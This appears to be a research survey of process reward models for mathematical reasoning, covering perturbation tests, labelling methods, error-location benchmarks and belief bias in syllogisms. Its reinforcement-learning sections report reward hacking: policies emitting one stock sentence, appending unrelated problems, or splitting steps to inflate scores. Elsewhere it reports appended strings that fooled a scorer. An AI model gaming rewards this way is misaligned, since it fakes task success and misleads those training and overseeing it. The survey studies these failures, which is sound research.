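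Qwen's scores fell least when the question was missing, more when it was shuffled and most when its numbers were different, which is the order a perfect checker would produce in the pen problem. But the 0.32 drop for shuffling is too small for a good checker, because a solution about Jeff's walk to work does not answer a question about the length of a rope. Qwen may be reacting to direct contradictions. "Jeff walks 3 miles" contradicts a question in which his workplace is 8 miles away, but it does not contradict anything in the rope question.

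None of this measures whether either model detects invalid inferences. Three of the four meaning-altering changes affect only the question. The fourth adds false assumptions to the solution, but adding a premise never makes a valid inference invalid. If 24 − 9 = 15 follows from the earlier lines, it still follows after someone adds that all the pens are blue. Qwen's response to these assumptions is therefore evidence that it detects unsupported premises, which is a matter of soundness.

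Tiwari and colleagues also found that adding certain strings of text to flawed solutions could raise the smaller Skywork model's scores close to the maximum, but this mostly failed with the two 7-billion-parameter models.

### Changes that leave a solution correct or incorrect

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, approached the problem from the other side. They changed solutions in ways that should not affect their correctness and measured whether the scores still tracked it. They used five process reward models and 4,687 reasoning chains, most of them for problems from MATH500 and GSM8K. The three changes were:

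- adding steps that restate earlier results
- reordering steps that do not depend on each other
- adding phrases such as "clearly" or "by definition"

Their main measure is the Pearson correlation between score and correctness, which is 0 if the two have no linear relation and 1 if they have a perfect positive one. They count a solution as correct if its final answer is correct. For comparison, they asked Llama 3, a general language model with 8 billion parameters, to judge each solution.

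| Model | Correlation before | Drop after restatements | Drop after reordering | Drop after confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.011 |
| Qwen | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3 as critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

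The starting correlations are at least as informative as the drops. Shihab and colleagues had a language model make half of the chains incorrect by inserting an error in the middle of each and continuing from it, in the same style, to a wrong answer. They reviewed 200 of these and found that 98 per cent had kept the original style. Xu and colleagues' experiment lacked a test in which a step goes wrong but the writing stays the same, and this comes close to one. A model that detected only fluency should have a correlation near zero on such data. Four of the five models had correlations of about 0.4, and only RLHFlow came close to zero.

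A correlation of 0.43 is still modest. If correct and incorrect solutions were equally common and scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen correct solution would outscore an incorrect one about 75 per cent of the time. For RLHFlow, the figure would be 56 per cent. Some of the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones may come from recognising wrong answers or false statements, since the inserted errors included miscalculations and sign errors as well as faulty logic.

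The drops partly depend on how Shihab and colleagues combined the step scores. They took the average for every model, including Qwen, for which Tiwari and colleagues used the minimum. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average score of r̄_new, the average changes by

m / (k + m) × (r̄_new − r̄)

provided that the scores of the original steps stay the same. Suppose a solution has one good step, scored 0.9, and one bad step, scored 0.1. Its average is 0.5. Two restatements of the good step, also scored 0.9, raise the average to 0.7. The reward model has made no mistake, because the restatements are true and the bad step still has a low score. The minimum would have stayed at 0.1. With averaging, restatements raised Qwen's score by more than a tenth in 47.6 per cent of cases, but this need not happen when developers use the minimum.

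Reordering looks like a fairer test of validity for models that only check inferences, because swapping two independent steps leaves every inference intact and should not change the scores. Math-Shepherd and Skywork, which lost 40 and 28 per cent of their correlation under reordering, instead estimate eventual success. The average of such estimates depends on order even for a perfect predictor. In a three-step solution with one fatal error, the average is 0 if the error comes first, because the chance of success is zero from the start. If a correct step comes first, the scores might be 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.33.

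Some reordered solutions may also have deserved lower scores. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered solutions and judged 11.3 per cent of the reordered ones to be invalid. Shihab and colleagues report that they filtered out invalid cases, but the annotators did not check the whole set.

The critic lost almost none of its correlation, although that correlation started lower than every reward model's except RLHFlow's. It gave one verdict on the whole solution, so there were no step scores to average. Shihab and colleagues treat the critic as a control and do not recommend such critics over process reward models in general.

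### Training a language model on the scores

A reward model can do well on ordinary solutions and still fail when another model learns to maximise its score. Tiwari and colleagues tested this by training a general language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult high-school competition. The only reward for the policy, as the model in training is called, was the score from a process reward model.

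The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the policy write several solutions to each problem. It then calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable. Only the differences within a group matter.

When the smaller Skywork model supplied the reward, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 per cent, or about one of the 30 problems in that year's examination. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

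The sentence contains no mathematics and therefore no mathematical error, so a perfect checker of individual steps would also accept it. The total reward was the lowest step score, so once the first step scored 1.0, further steps could not raise the total, and an error in any of them could lower it. Once all the solutions in a group were identical, every advantage was zero and the reward stopped changing the policy. The collapse shows a serious failure of the reward, which did not require an answer to the question, but almost nothing about whether the Qwen model can tell a valid step from an invalid one.

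The Skywork run is more relevant to the claim about fluency, because that policy continued to write full solutions. Tiwari and colleagues took its solutions to the 2025 AIME problems, which it had not practised on, and rephrased them without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for the policy before training
- 0.641 after training
- 0.472 after training and rephrasing

Training raised the score from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered the score to 0.472, removing 0.169, or 43 per cent, of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this share to style and call the other 57 per cent the content component.

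The rephrasing result is good evidence that the policy exploited wording. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02, so tests on ordinary solutions can miss a weakness that training exposes. The exact share of the gain due to wording is uncertain because some of the drop might come from the rephrasing itself. A fair comparison would also rephrase the solutions from before training. The rest of the gain may not reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly improved and a rephrased solution keeps its length, structure and any unsupported claims.

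### Weak policies and better rewards

A policy with 1.5 billion parameters had little chance of solving AIME problems. GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the policy generates. If it almost never generates a correct one, the solutions in a group differ in wording, length and the kind of mistake, and even a good reward model would give the policy little to learn from.

*Kevin* (2025), a study of training language models to write code for graphics processors, supports this explanation. It reports that such exploitation, known as reward hacking, typically appears when a task is too hard for the model. A small policy often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. The study used a stronger base model to prevent this, but some reward hacking remained, so a weak policy is only part of the explanation.

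In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger policy, a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model. Their reward model checked each step in writing and then gave a verdict on the answer, and only the verdict set the reward. The policy's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 3.3 to 30.0 per cent, or from one problem to nine. Across six benchmarks, it reached 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for a policy trained with an outcome reward.

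This policy could solve 26.7 per cent of the AIME problems when it had 16 attempts at each, although its starting accuracy of 3.3 per cent was similarly low to that of the policy in *Reward Under Attack*. Training used 16 attempts per problem, so there were correct solutions to reinforce. It also used a different set of problems, 17,000 in total.

This success depended on format rules that required each solution to contain exactly one final answer, with nothing after it. Without the rules, the reward from the process reward models reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The policy had learned to attempt the problem and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the reward model scored the added one. This is direct evidence that a reward model can give a high reward to a solution that does not answer the question, which was Xu and colleagues' main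 concern. The format rules prevented this without improving the reward model itself.

Rewards for individual steps created other loopholes. Rahman and colleagues tried a reward of

0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. If a solution has one bad step out of five, the fraction is 0.8. Splitting the four good steps into 19 raises it to 0.95 and the reward by 0.06, and the bad step is still there. The policy did learn to split simple operations, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 to 39 steps. A different reward, which divided each step's score by the number of steps, led the policy to put the entire solution into a single step.

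Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Stop Summation*, that training depended heavily on how step scores were combined. Adding up the scores made training collapse almost immediately. Introductory "thinking" steps earned high scores, so the policy wrote more of them and stopped solving the problem. When they used the lowest score instead, training on process rewards alone matched training on known answers and needed only about 30 per cent as many training steps.

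Using the minimum step reward does not prevent collapse by itself, as training with the Qwen reward model showed. Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink to one step or none, and changed how they calculated the advantage to prevent this. They trained their best model with process rewards and known answers for a tenth of the data.

Known answers can also help late in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), language models learned to edit videos with software tools. After 30 updates, the process reward was still rising but the reward for the finished result was falling. The models kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the process reward's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem.

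### Training on errors that fool the model

Tiwari and colleagues recommend training reward models on adversarial examples. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) had tried a version of this a few months earlier in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They trained two language models against each other. A generator rewrote a correct step, and a process reward model judged whether the result was correct. The generator earned 1 point if it wrote an incorrect step that the reward model accepted, 0 if the reward model caught the error, and −1 if the step was still correct. The reward model gained a point for a right decision and lost one for a wrong one. As the reward model improved, the generator had to write subtler errors.

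In one problem about a die, the generator began by miscounting the odd faces. Later, it calculated the probabilities for two cases correctly but took their plain average instead of the weighted average the problem required. The later error is useful for training because the conclusion doesn't follow even though every calculation is right.

Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide four solver models on five mathematical benchmarks. They report accuracy 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best existing process reward model they trained for comparison. That model learned from step labels produced by a tree search. Averaging their published scores directly gives a gain of 2.3 points.

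At least one average published by Juneja and colleagues is also wrong. With one solver, they give the comparison model's average as 72.6, but its scores on the five benchmarks average 79.9. The model beat a prompting method on four benchmarks and trailed it by 0.9 points on the fifth, so no weighting of the benchmarks could put its average 7.6 points behind, as the paper reports. Juneja and colleagues use the incorrect average to argue that older process reward models become less useful as solvers get larger.

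They also trained a 12-billion-parameter policy on the scores. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 76.8 to 86.8 per cent, compared with 80.0 per cent for training on final answers, and it also improved on the other four benchmarks. Optimising against a process reward model therefore doesn't have to end in collapse. But this policy could already solve most of the MATH500 problems, so the result does not show that adversarial training would have prevented the failures with the much weaker policy on AIME.

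The training labels only approximate validity. An automatic check determines whether a rewritten step is wrong by comparing its symbols, numbers and results with those in the original. A valid step that differs from the original could fail this check.

Most of the errors that the finished reward model missed concern validity. It accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test, which requires terms that alternate in sign, to a series whose terms do not. It also accepted a proof that applied Jensen's inequality for concave functions to values where the function is not concave. The proof's conclusion is true, but its argument does not establish it. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their 8-billion-parameter generator was too small to write convincing errors of this kind.

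## Finding the first wrong step in human-labelled solutions

Shihab, Tiwari and their colleagues tested reward models on deliberately inserted errors. In ordinary use, the errors are ones a language model made while writing the solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 unedited solutions and had mathematicians mark the first wrong step in each, if there was one. The model being tested has to identify that step or report that there is no error.

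Finding the first wrong step is closer to verification than best-of-N selection is, because the scorer has to accept or reject each solution individually. With a process reward model, the predicted error is the first step that scores below a threshold.

### The solutions and the score

Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, another collection of olympiad-level problems. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could consult a reference solution. They counted wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications as errors, but did not record which kind they had found. A ProcessBench score therefore can't separate a model's ability to detect invalid deductions from its ability to detect wrong calculations.

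Three annotators read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution if no three annotators agreed, which removed about 30 per cent. The remaining errors are ones experts can agree on, so the benchmark probably under-represents disputes about whether a step needed more justification.

Many solutions with the right final answer contained an error, like the pen solution that gives 4 × 6 as 26. These made up 3.5 per cent of the correct-answer solutions for GSM8K, 18.8 for MATH, 32.2 for OlympiadBench and 51.8 for Omni-MATH. Outcome reward models are trained on labels that depend only on the final answer, so on the hardest problems about half of the solutions labelled correct contain an error.

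The score combines two accuracies. Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which the scorer names the right step, and b the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The usual F1 score in machine learning combines other quantities, so some researchers call this one "balanced F1". Suppose that three scorers each read ten flawed and ten flawless solutions:

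| Scorer | First errors found | Flawless solutions accepted | Average accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Lenient | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 65 | 55.4 |
| Even-handed | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 65 | 64.6 |

A scorer that accepts every solution averages 50 across the two accuracies, but its F1 is zero. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower accuracy, so accepting correct solutions can't make up for missing errors. The task is also stricter than rejecting bad solutions. A scorer that names step 5 when the first error is in step 3 gets no credit, even though it correctly rejected the solution.

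### How developers label steps

A process reward model needs a label for every step in its training data. People can provide the labels, as they did for the public 2023 dataset PRM800K, but *SCAN* (2025) describes this as highly costly. A large language model can judge the steps instead. Many developers cut the solution off after the step, have a language model write several continuations, and count how many reach the known answer, which involves no judgement of the step itself.

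*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives the two usual versions of the label for K continuations:

- soft label = (continuations that reach the right answer) / K
- hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise

In the earlier pen problem, Maya buys 4 packs of 6 pens and gives 9 away. Suppose a solution begins, "9 is an odd number, so Maya has an odd number of pens left." The inference is invalid, because if she had started with 25 pens, she would have 16 left, which is even. But the conclusion is true here, and nothing later depends on it. A language model that continues from this line will usually calculate 24 − 9 = 15. If seven of eight continuations do so, the soft label is 0.875 and the hard label is 1, so training teaches the reward model to give the invalid step a high score.

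Hard labels are especially likely to mark a bad step as correct. If each continuation reaches the right answer with probability p, the chance of a positive label from eight continuations is 1 − (1 − p)^8. A model that recovers from a bad step only a quarter of the time therefore still gives that step a positive label 90 per cent of the time. On difficult problems, hard labels can also mark a correct step as wrong. If the model reaches the right answer only 5 per cent of the time after a correct step, the step gets a label of 0 in 66 per cent of cases.

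Sampling continuations for every step also takes a lot of computation. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes using binary search to find the first bad step. This takes less computation, but the labels still measure the chance of success.

### Comparing the labels

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on labels from each source. This team and the ProcessBench team are both part of Alibaba's Qwen group, and several people worked on both papers. The table gives F1 on ProcessBench and average accuracy in best-of-8 selection on seven other test sets. Math-Shepherd is a public set of labels made by sampling continuations.

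| Labels | Training samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3 |
| Continuations (own data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model judge (own data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

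The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison, because the team labelled the same solutions in both ways. Labels from sampled continuations worked better for grade-school problems and much worse for olympiad problems. On OlympiadBench, the model trained on them accepted only 41.3 per cent of the flawless solutions, compared with 97.1 per cent for the model trained on the judge's labels. One would expect this if the continuations often failed after correct steps. Rejecting so many solutions did not help the model find errors, since it identified the first wrong step in only 12.7 per cent of the flawed ones.

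The model trained on Math-Shepherd had the opposite problem and accepted almost every Omni-MATH solution. It accepted 95.0 per cent of the flawless solutions and found 4.0 per cent of the errors.

Human labels gave the best average with the least data, even though all of them were for MATH problems. It is uncertain how much of this lead comes from better labels, because the human-labelled solutions were different from the others, and the people who labelled PRM800K may have used much the same standard for a correct step as ProcessBench's annotators.

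The models ranked very differently on best-of-8 selection. The model trained on the team's own sampled labels came first, but no model beat a majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2 per cent. Zhang and colleagues write that training on human labels gave the worst result in this test, but their table puts Math-Shepherd lower, and the differences between the models are small.

They point out that best-of-N selection counts a flawed solution as a success if its final answer is right. A reward model can therefore lose a point for marking down the solution with 26 pens. They also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest step score to the final-answer step, and took this as a sign that the models had shifted from assessing the process to assessing the outcome. Best-of-N accuracy, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence of how well a reward model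 checks reasoning, including in Xu and colleagues' results.

To fix this, the team kept only the solutions for which the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the error was, about 40 per cent of the 860,000 samples. A model trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Hard labels also worked much better than soft ones after filtering, though there had been little difference before. Agreement helps with errors like the odd-number line about Maya's pens, which would pass the continuation check but not a competent judge, so the solution would be dropped from the training set.

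The team released the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, which include the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Tiwari and colleagues tested. The 72-billion-parameter version has an average F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench. More recent work has not clearly overtaken this series. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that its method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2 per cent on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but that the Qwen model was still the strongest overall in its comparison. A model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1. The paper concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for this task.

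### Which errors the models miss

Unlike ProcessBench, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by type. GPT-4o rewrote fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain a particular kind of error, so the errors are again artificial. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and approved the change in over 92 per cent of those.

The table gives the share of faulty steps that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking each caught. Gemini is a general reasoning model from Google that Song and colleagues prompted to act as a critic.

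| Type of error | Qwen 72B | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 5.4 | 47.1 |
| Circular logic | 22.8 | 44.0 |
| Missing conditions | 24.1 | 28.0 |
| Subtly altered statements | 44.3 | 37.0 |
| Statements that contradict known facts | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| Contradictions between steps | 54.5 | 68.5 |
| Rules borrowed from the wrong domain | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| False statements made confidently | 64.1 | 55.8 |

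The Qwen model accepted 90 to 97 per cent of the correct steps in these categories, while Gemini accepted 83 to 92 per cent, so some of Gemini's advantage comes from being stricter.

The result for redundant steps is weak evidence of how well reward models check solutions, because a step that repeats a calculation is still correct and a reward model trained to detect errors should accept it.

Missing-condition errors bear more directly on validity. Suppose a solution goes from x² = 3x to x = 3. The conclusion follows only if x is not zero, which the solution has not established. The step contains no false calculation for a scorer to detect. Both models missed about three quarters of these errors. Juneja and colleagues' reward model similarly accepted theorems applied where their conditions did not hold.

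Contradictions between steps are easier to catch than missing conditions. If a solution gives Maya 24 pens in one line and 26 in another, a scorer can find the conflict by comparing the two lines, without working out whether one step follows from another. The Qwen model caught more than twice as many contradictions as missing conditions, which suggests that it is better at detecting wrong statements than missing support.

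Circular logic is a less certain case. In the benchmark's example, the problem is to find x³ − 2x + 1 given that x² − x − 1 = 0. The altered solution assumes the value is 2, substitutes x + 1 for x², and states that simplifying confirms the assumption. This is circular because it assumes what it needed to prove, but it is valid in the strict sense, since a statement always follows from itself. The simplification also works without the assumption: x(x + 1) − 2x + 1 equals x² − x + 1, which is 2. A scorer that did the algebra might reasonably accept the last step, and the benchmark would count this as a miss.

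Song and colleagues also compared PRMBench scores with best-of-8 accuracy, using Somers' D, a measure of how well two rankings agree that runs from −1 to 1. They highlight a value of −0.05 for seven reward models on two test sets, but their appendix reports 0.28 for 13 models on four test sets. The two measures seem weakly related at best, which fits the results for the different kinds of labels.

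### Olympiad proofs

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and fairly weak models wrote the solutions. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test from Salesforce AI Research, which also ran the question-removal experiment. It uses 80 recent competition problems. Nearly half came from the 2023 and 2024 shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad, 12 from the Putnam competition for university students, and the rest from other national and international olympiads.

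Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote one solution per problem. The team removed badly formatted solutions and kept 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Over three quarters of these answer open-ended problems, where a scorer can't just compare the final result with its own answer.

Annotation took more than 500 hours. Of the 52 annotators, 35 had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed. A step counts as correct only if it follows from the problem and earlier correct steps, and if every theorem it uses is stated correctly and has its conditions met. A step that depends on an earlier error counts as wrong even if its own logic is sound. The annotators marked 1,080 steps as correct and 780 as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 produced four flawless solutions out of 72.

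The three tasks are to label every step, decide whether the whole solution is correct, and name the first wrong step. The last task is the same as in ProcessBench and is scored the same way. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but 37.3 here.

That score is based on fewer solutions than the benchmark contains. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the 200 solutions to choose each reward model's threshold, and the published percentages for the Qwen models fit a test on only 100 solutions, 18 flawless and 82 flawed. The 72-billion-parameter model accepted 10 of the 18 flawless solutions and correctly identified the first wrong step in 23 of the 82 flawed ones. The resulting F1 has a standard error of about 5 points, so the fall of 41 points is far too large to be due to chance.

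The same model rejected 64 of the 82 flawed solutions in the whole-solution task. So in half of the flawed solutions, it gave a low score to some step but not to the first wrong one. It also rejected 8 of the 18 flawless solutions. Its low F1 therefore comes more from mislocating the first error than from failing to detect that a solution was flawed.

Pandit and colleagues describe its score as well below the 50 they assign to random guessing. That baseline is appropriate for labelling single steps but not for finding the first error. A verifier that tossed a coin at every step would accept a flawless nine-step solution about once in 512 attempts, and its F1 would be close to zero.

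### Reward models and written critiques

Pandit and colleagues gave the same tasks to generative verifiers, which here were general language models instructed to explain their judgements before giving a verdict. The table shows how the models labelled individual steps and how well they found the first error, measured by F1.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | F1, first error |
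|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 78.6 | 52.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 96.8 | 15.3 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 87.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

The best generative verifiers did much better than any process reward model. But they were newer and more capable models, so the comparison does not show that writing a critique made the difference. Among models of the same generation, the process reward models did better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model scored more than twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model of the same size, though the tuned thresholds may have helped the reward models a little.

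The weak generative verifiers failed by accepting nearly everything. Llama 3.3 found the first error in only 2 of 158 flawed solutions. Almost all the generative verifiers accepted a high share of correct steps, and their scores differed mainly because some caught more wrong steps than others. Their ranking roughly matched their ability to solve hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggest that a verifier may need some minimum problem-solving ability.

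Giving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B more time to reason raised its F1 for labelling single steps from 61.5 at the lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at the highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference. Changing the form of the request helped one model and hurt another. When GPT-5 labelled every step and Pandit and colleagues took the first one it rejected, its F1 for the first error rose from 69.7 to 75.7. The same change lowered the score of a weaker model, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, from 45.2 to 33.6.

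GPT-5, Gemini and Claude also judged their own solutions, and the share of steps they judged correctly was usually higher than the share they had written correctly. Pandit and colleagues read this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a verifier that accepted every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps the solver got right, so the two shares would be equal. For the verifier's share to be higher, the errors it catches only have to slightly outnumber its false alarms.

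These scores date from October 2025, and later models may do considerably better.

### Why the scores fell

Harder mathematics explains part of the drop. The writers and annotation rules are nearly the same across ProcessBench's four problem sets, yet the reward model trained on human labels fell from 68.2 on GSM8K to 44.3 on Omni-MATH. The Qwen reward model's average of 78.3 includes the grade-school problems, so comparing Hard2Verify with the Omni-MATH part alone would be fairer and would probably show a smaller drop.

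The stricter standard of justification probably contributes too, but less than the rules suggest. The rule against steps that depend on earlier errors can't affect the search for the first error, because nothing before that error is wrong. ProcessBench's annotators also counted missing justifications as errors. But Hard2Verify spells out the requirement in much more detail and lacks ProcessBench's 30 per cent discard, which removed disputed cases. One of Hard2Verify's rules also makes the location of the first error somewhat arbitrary. If a proof overlooks a case, annotators mark its last step as wrong, so a verifier that flags the earlier step where the proof divides into cases gets no credit.

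Two examples from the verifier Seed-OSS-36B show that the standard covers different kinds of fault. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality at a single point and then treated it as an identity between polynomials. The verifier accepted this, although the conclusion does not follow. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 left out a branch of a case analysis, which is also a failure of validity. The annotators also complained that it had not specified an estimate needed to apply a theorem, but this could be a matter of exposition. Pandit and colleagues do not report how many of the 780 wrong steps are invalid and how many are only under-explained.

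Unfamiliar writing could plausibly explain the Qwen reward models' drop. Zhang and colleagues built the models' training data from Qwen solutions to problems with known answers, and Qwen models also wrote many of the ProcessBench solutions. Hard2Verify contains exam-style proofs by three models from other companies, often with no final answer. But a mismatch with the reward models' training data can't explain why Llama 3.3 fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5, because it is not a reward model and had no such specialised training.

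GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught errors more easily in Claude's solutions than in GPT-5's or Gemini's, although the problems and marking rules were the same. This could be due to writing style, or to stronger models making subtler mistakes. Pandit and colleagues did not vary the possible causes one at a time. Researchers could isolate the effect of the marking standard by annotating ProcessBench's Omni-MATH solutions again under the Hard2Verify rules. To test the effect of style, they could rewrite the same proofs in another model's style while keeping the errors.

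## Judging validity when the conclusion is implausible

An invalid step in a mathematical solution often produces a false statement, so a scorer can catch many invalid steps just by recognising falsehoods. Syllogisms let researchers separate this ability from the ability to judge validity. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and its form alone determines whether it is valid. Changing its terms can make the conclusion true or false without affecting validity.

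Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give an example of each combination:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| **Invalid** | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

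The two valid arguments share one form, and the two invalid ones share another. The second form is invalid because something can need water without being a flower, just as a mouse needs oxygen without being an insect.

The whale argument must contain a false premise, because a valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion. A reader looking for sound arguments would be right to reject it, so a fair test of validity needs an instruction to take the premises as given. The rose argument is a cleaner test because all three of its lines are true and only the inference is wrong. A scorer that detects false statements but can't check inferences would accept it.

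### Belief bias in people

Evans, Barston and Pollard tested people on syllogisms in 1983. According to *Instructed to Bias* (2023), a study of cognitive biases in language models, they found that people tended to call believable conclusions valid and unbelievable ones invalid. Psychologists call this belief bias.

Many preference reward models learn from people's comparisons, so belief bias could reach them through the labels. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) argues that crowd workers are likely to rely on this bias because they earn more per hour if they work quickly. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) adds that time pressure strengthens the bias and recommends extra care when collecting preferences. Neither paper measures how much belief bias ends up in preference data.

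### Fourteen language models

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) was an early report of a similar bias in language models. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 newer models on 160 syllogisms. They wrote 40 and made three variants of each: one with nonsense words such as "blargs", one with the premises in reverse order, and one with both changes. They then compared accuracy on two groups:

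gap = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict

Twelve of the 14 models had a positive gap, and the average was 10.8 percentage points. Four models had gaps below 2 points: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B. All four judged about 99 per cent of the syllogisms correctly. Llama 3.2 3B had the largest gap, at 46.9 points.

Belief bias probably accounts for less than half of that 46.9-point gap. Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which made the groups very uneven. Their totals imply 64 invalid and 58 valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, but only 20 invalid and 18 valid ones with believable conclusions. A model that rejected every syllogism without reading it would be right on 64 of the 82 where logic and belief agree and 20 of the 78 where they conflict, a gap of 52 points.

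Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this. It accepted only 16 per cent of the valid syllogisms and about 2 per cent of the invalid ones. The published precision and recall figures make it possible to calculate the gap each model would have if believability had no effect on its answers:

| Model | Published gap | Gap expected without belief bias | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 42.9 | 4.0 |
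| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 29.8 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 2.4 | 10.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | 10.9 |

Several models still seem to show belief bias of around 10 points, including Gemma 3 27B, whose published gap has the opposite sign because the model accepted too many syllogisms. Some of the remaining difference could also come from differences in difficulty between the groups of syllogisms.

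### Validity and plausibility inside the network

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used a measure that avoids this problem. They compared valid arguments only with valid ones, and invalid arguments only with invalid ones. If A is the accuracy on each kind of argument, the content effect is

½ [ (A_valid, plausible − A_valid, implausible) + (A_invalid, implausible − A_invalid, plausible) ]

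where "plausible" means that the conclusion is true in the real world. A model that rejects everything has a content effect of zero, and one that judges only by plausibility has a content effect of 1.

The study's 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic. Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 61 per cent of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98 per cent of the invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 68 per cent of those with plausible ones. Its content effect, which measures how much plausibility affects judgments of validity, was 0.348, compared with 0.213 for Qwen3-14B.

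To look for a cause, the team examined the models' activations, the lists of numbers a network computes at each layer. They averaged the activations just before the model answered "valid", did the same for "invalid", and took the difference, which gave them a validity direction in the space of activations. They found a plausibility direction in the same way, using a separate task in which the model judged whether the conclusions alone were true.

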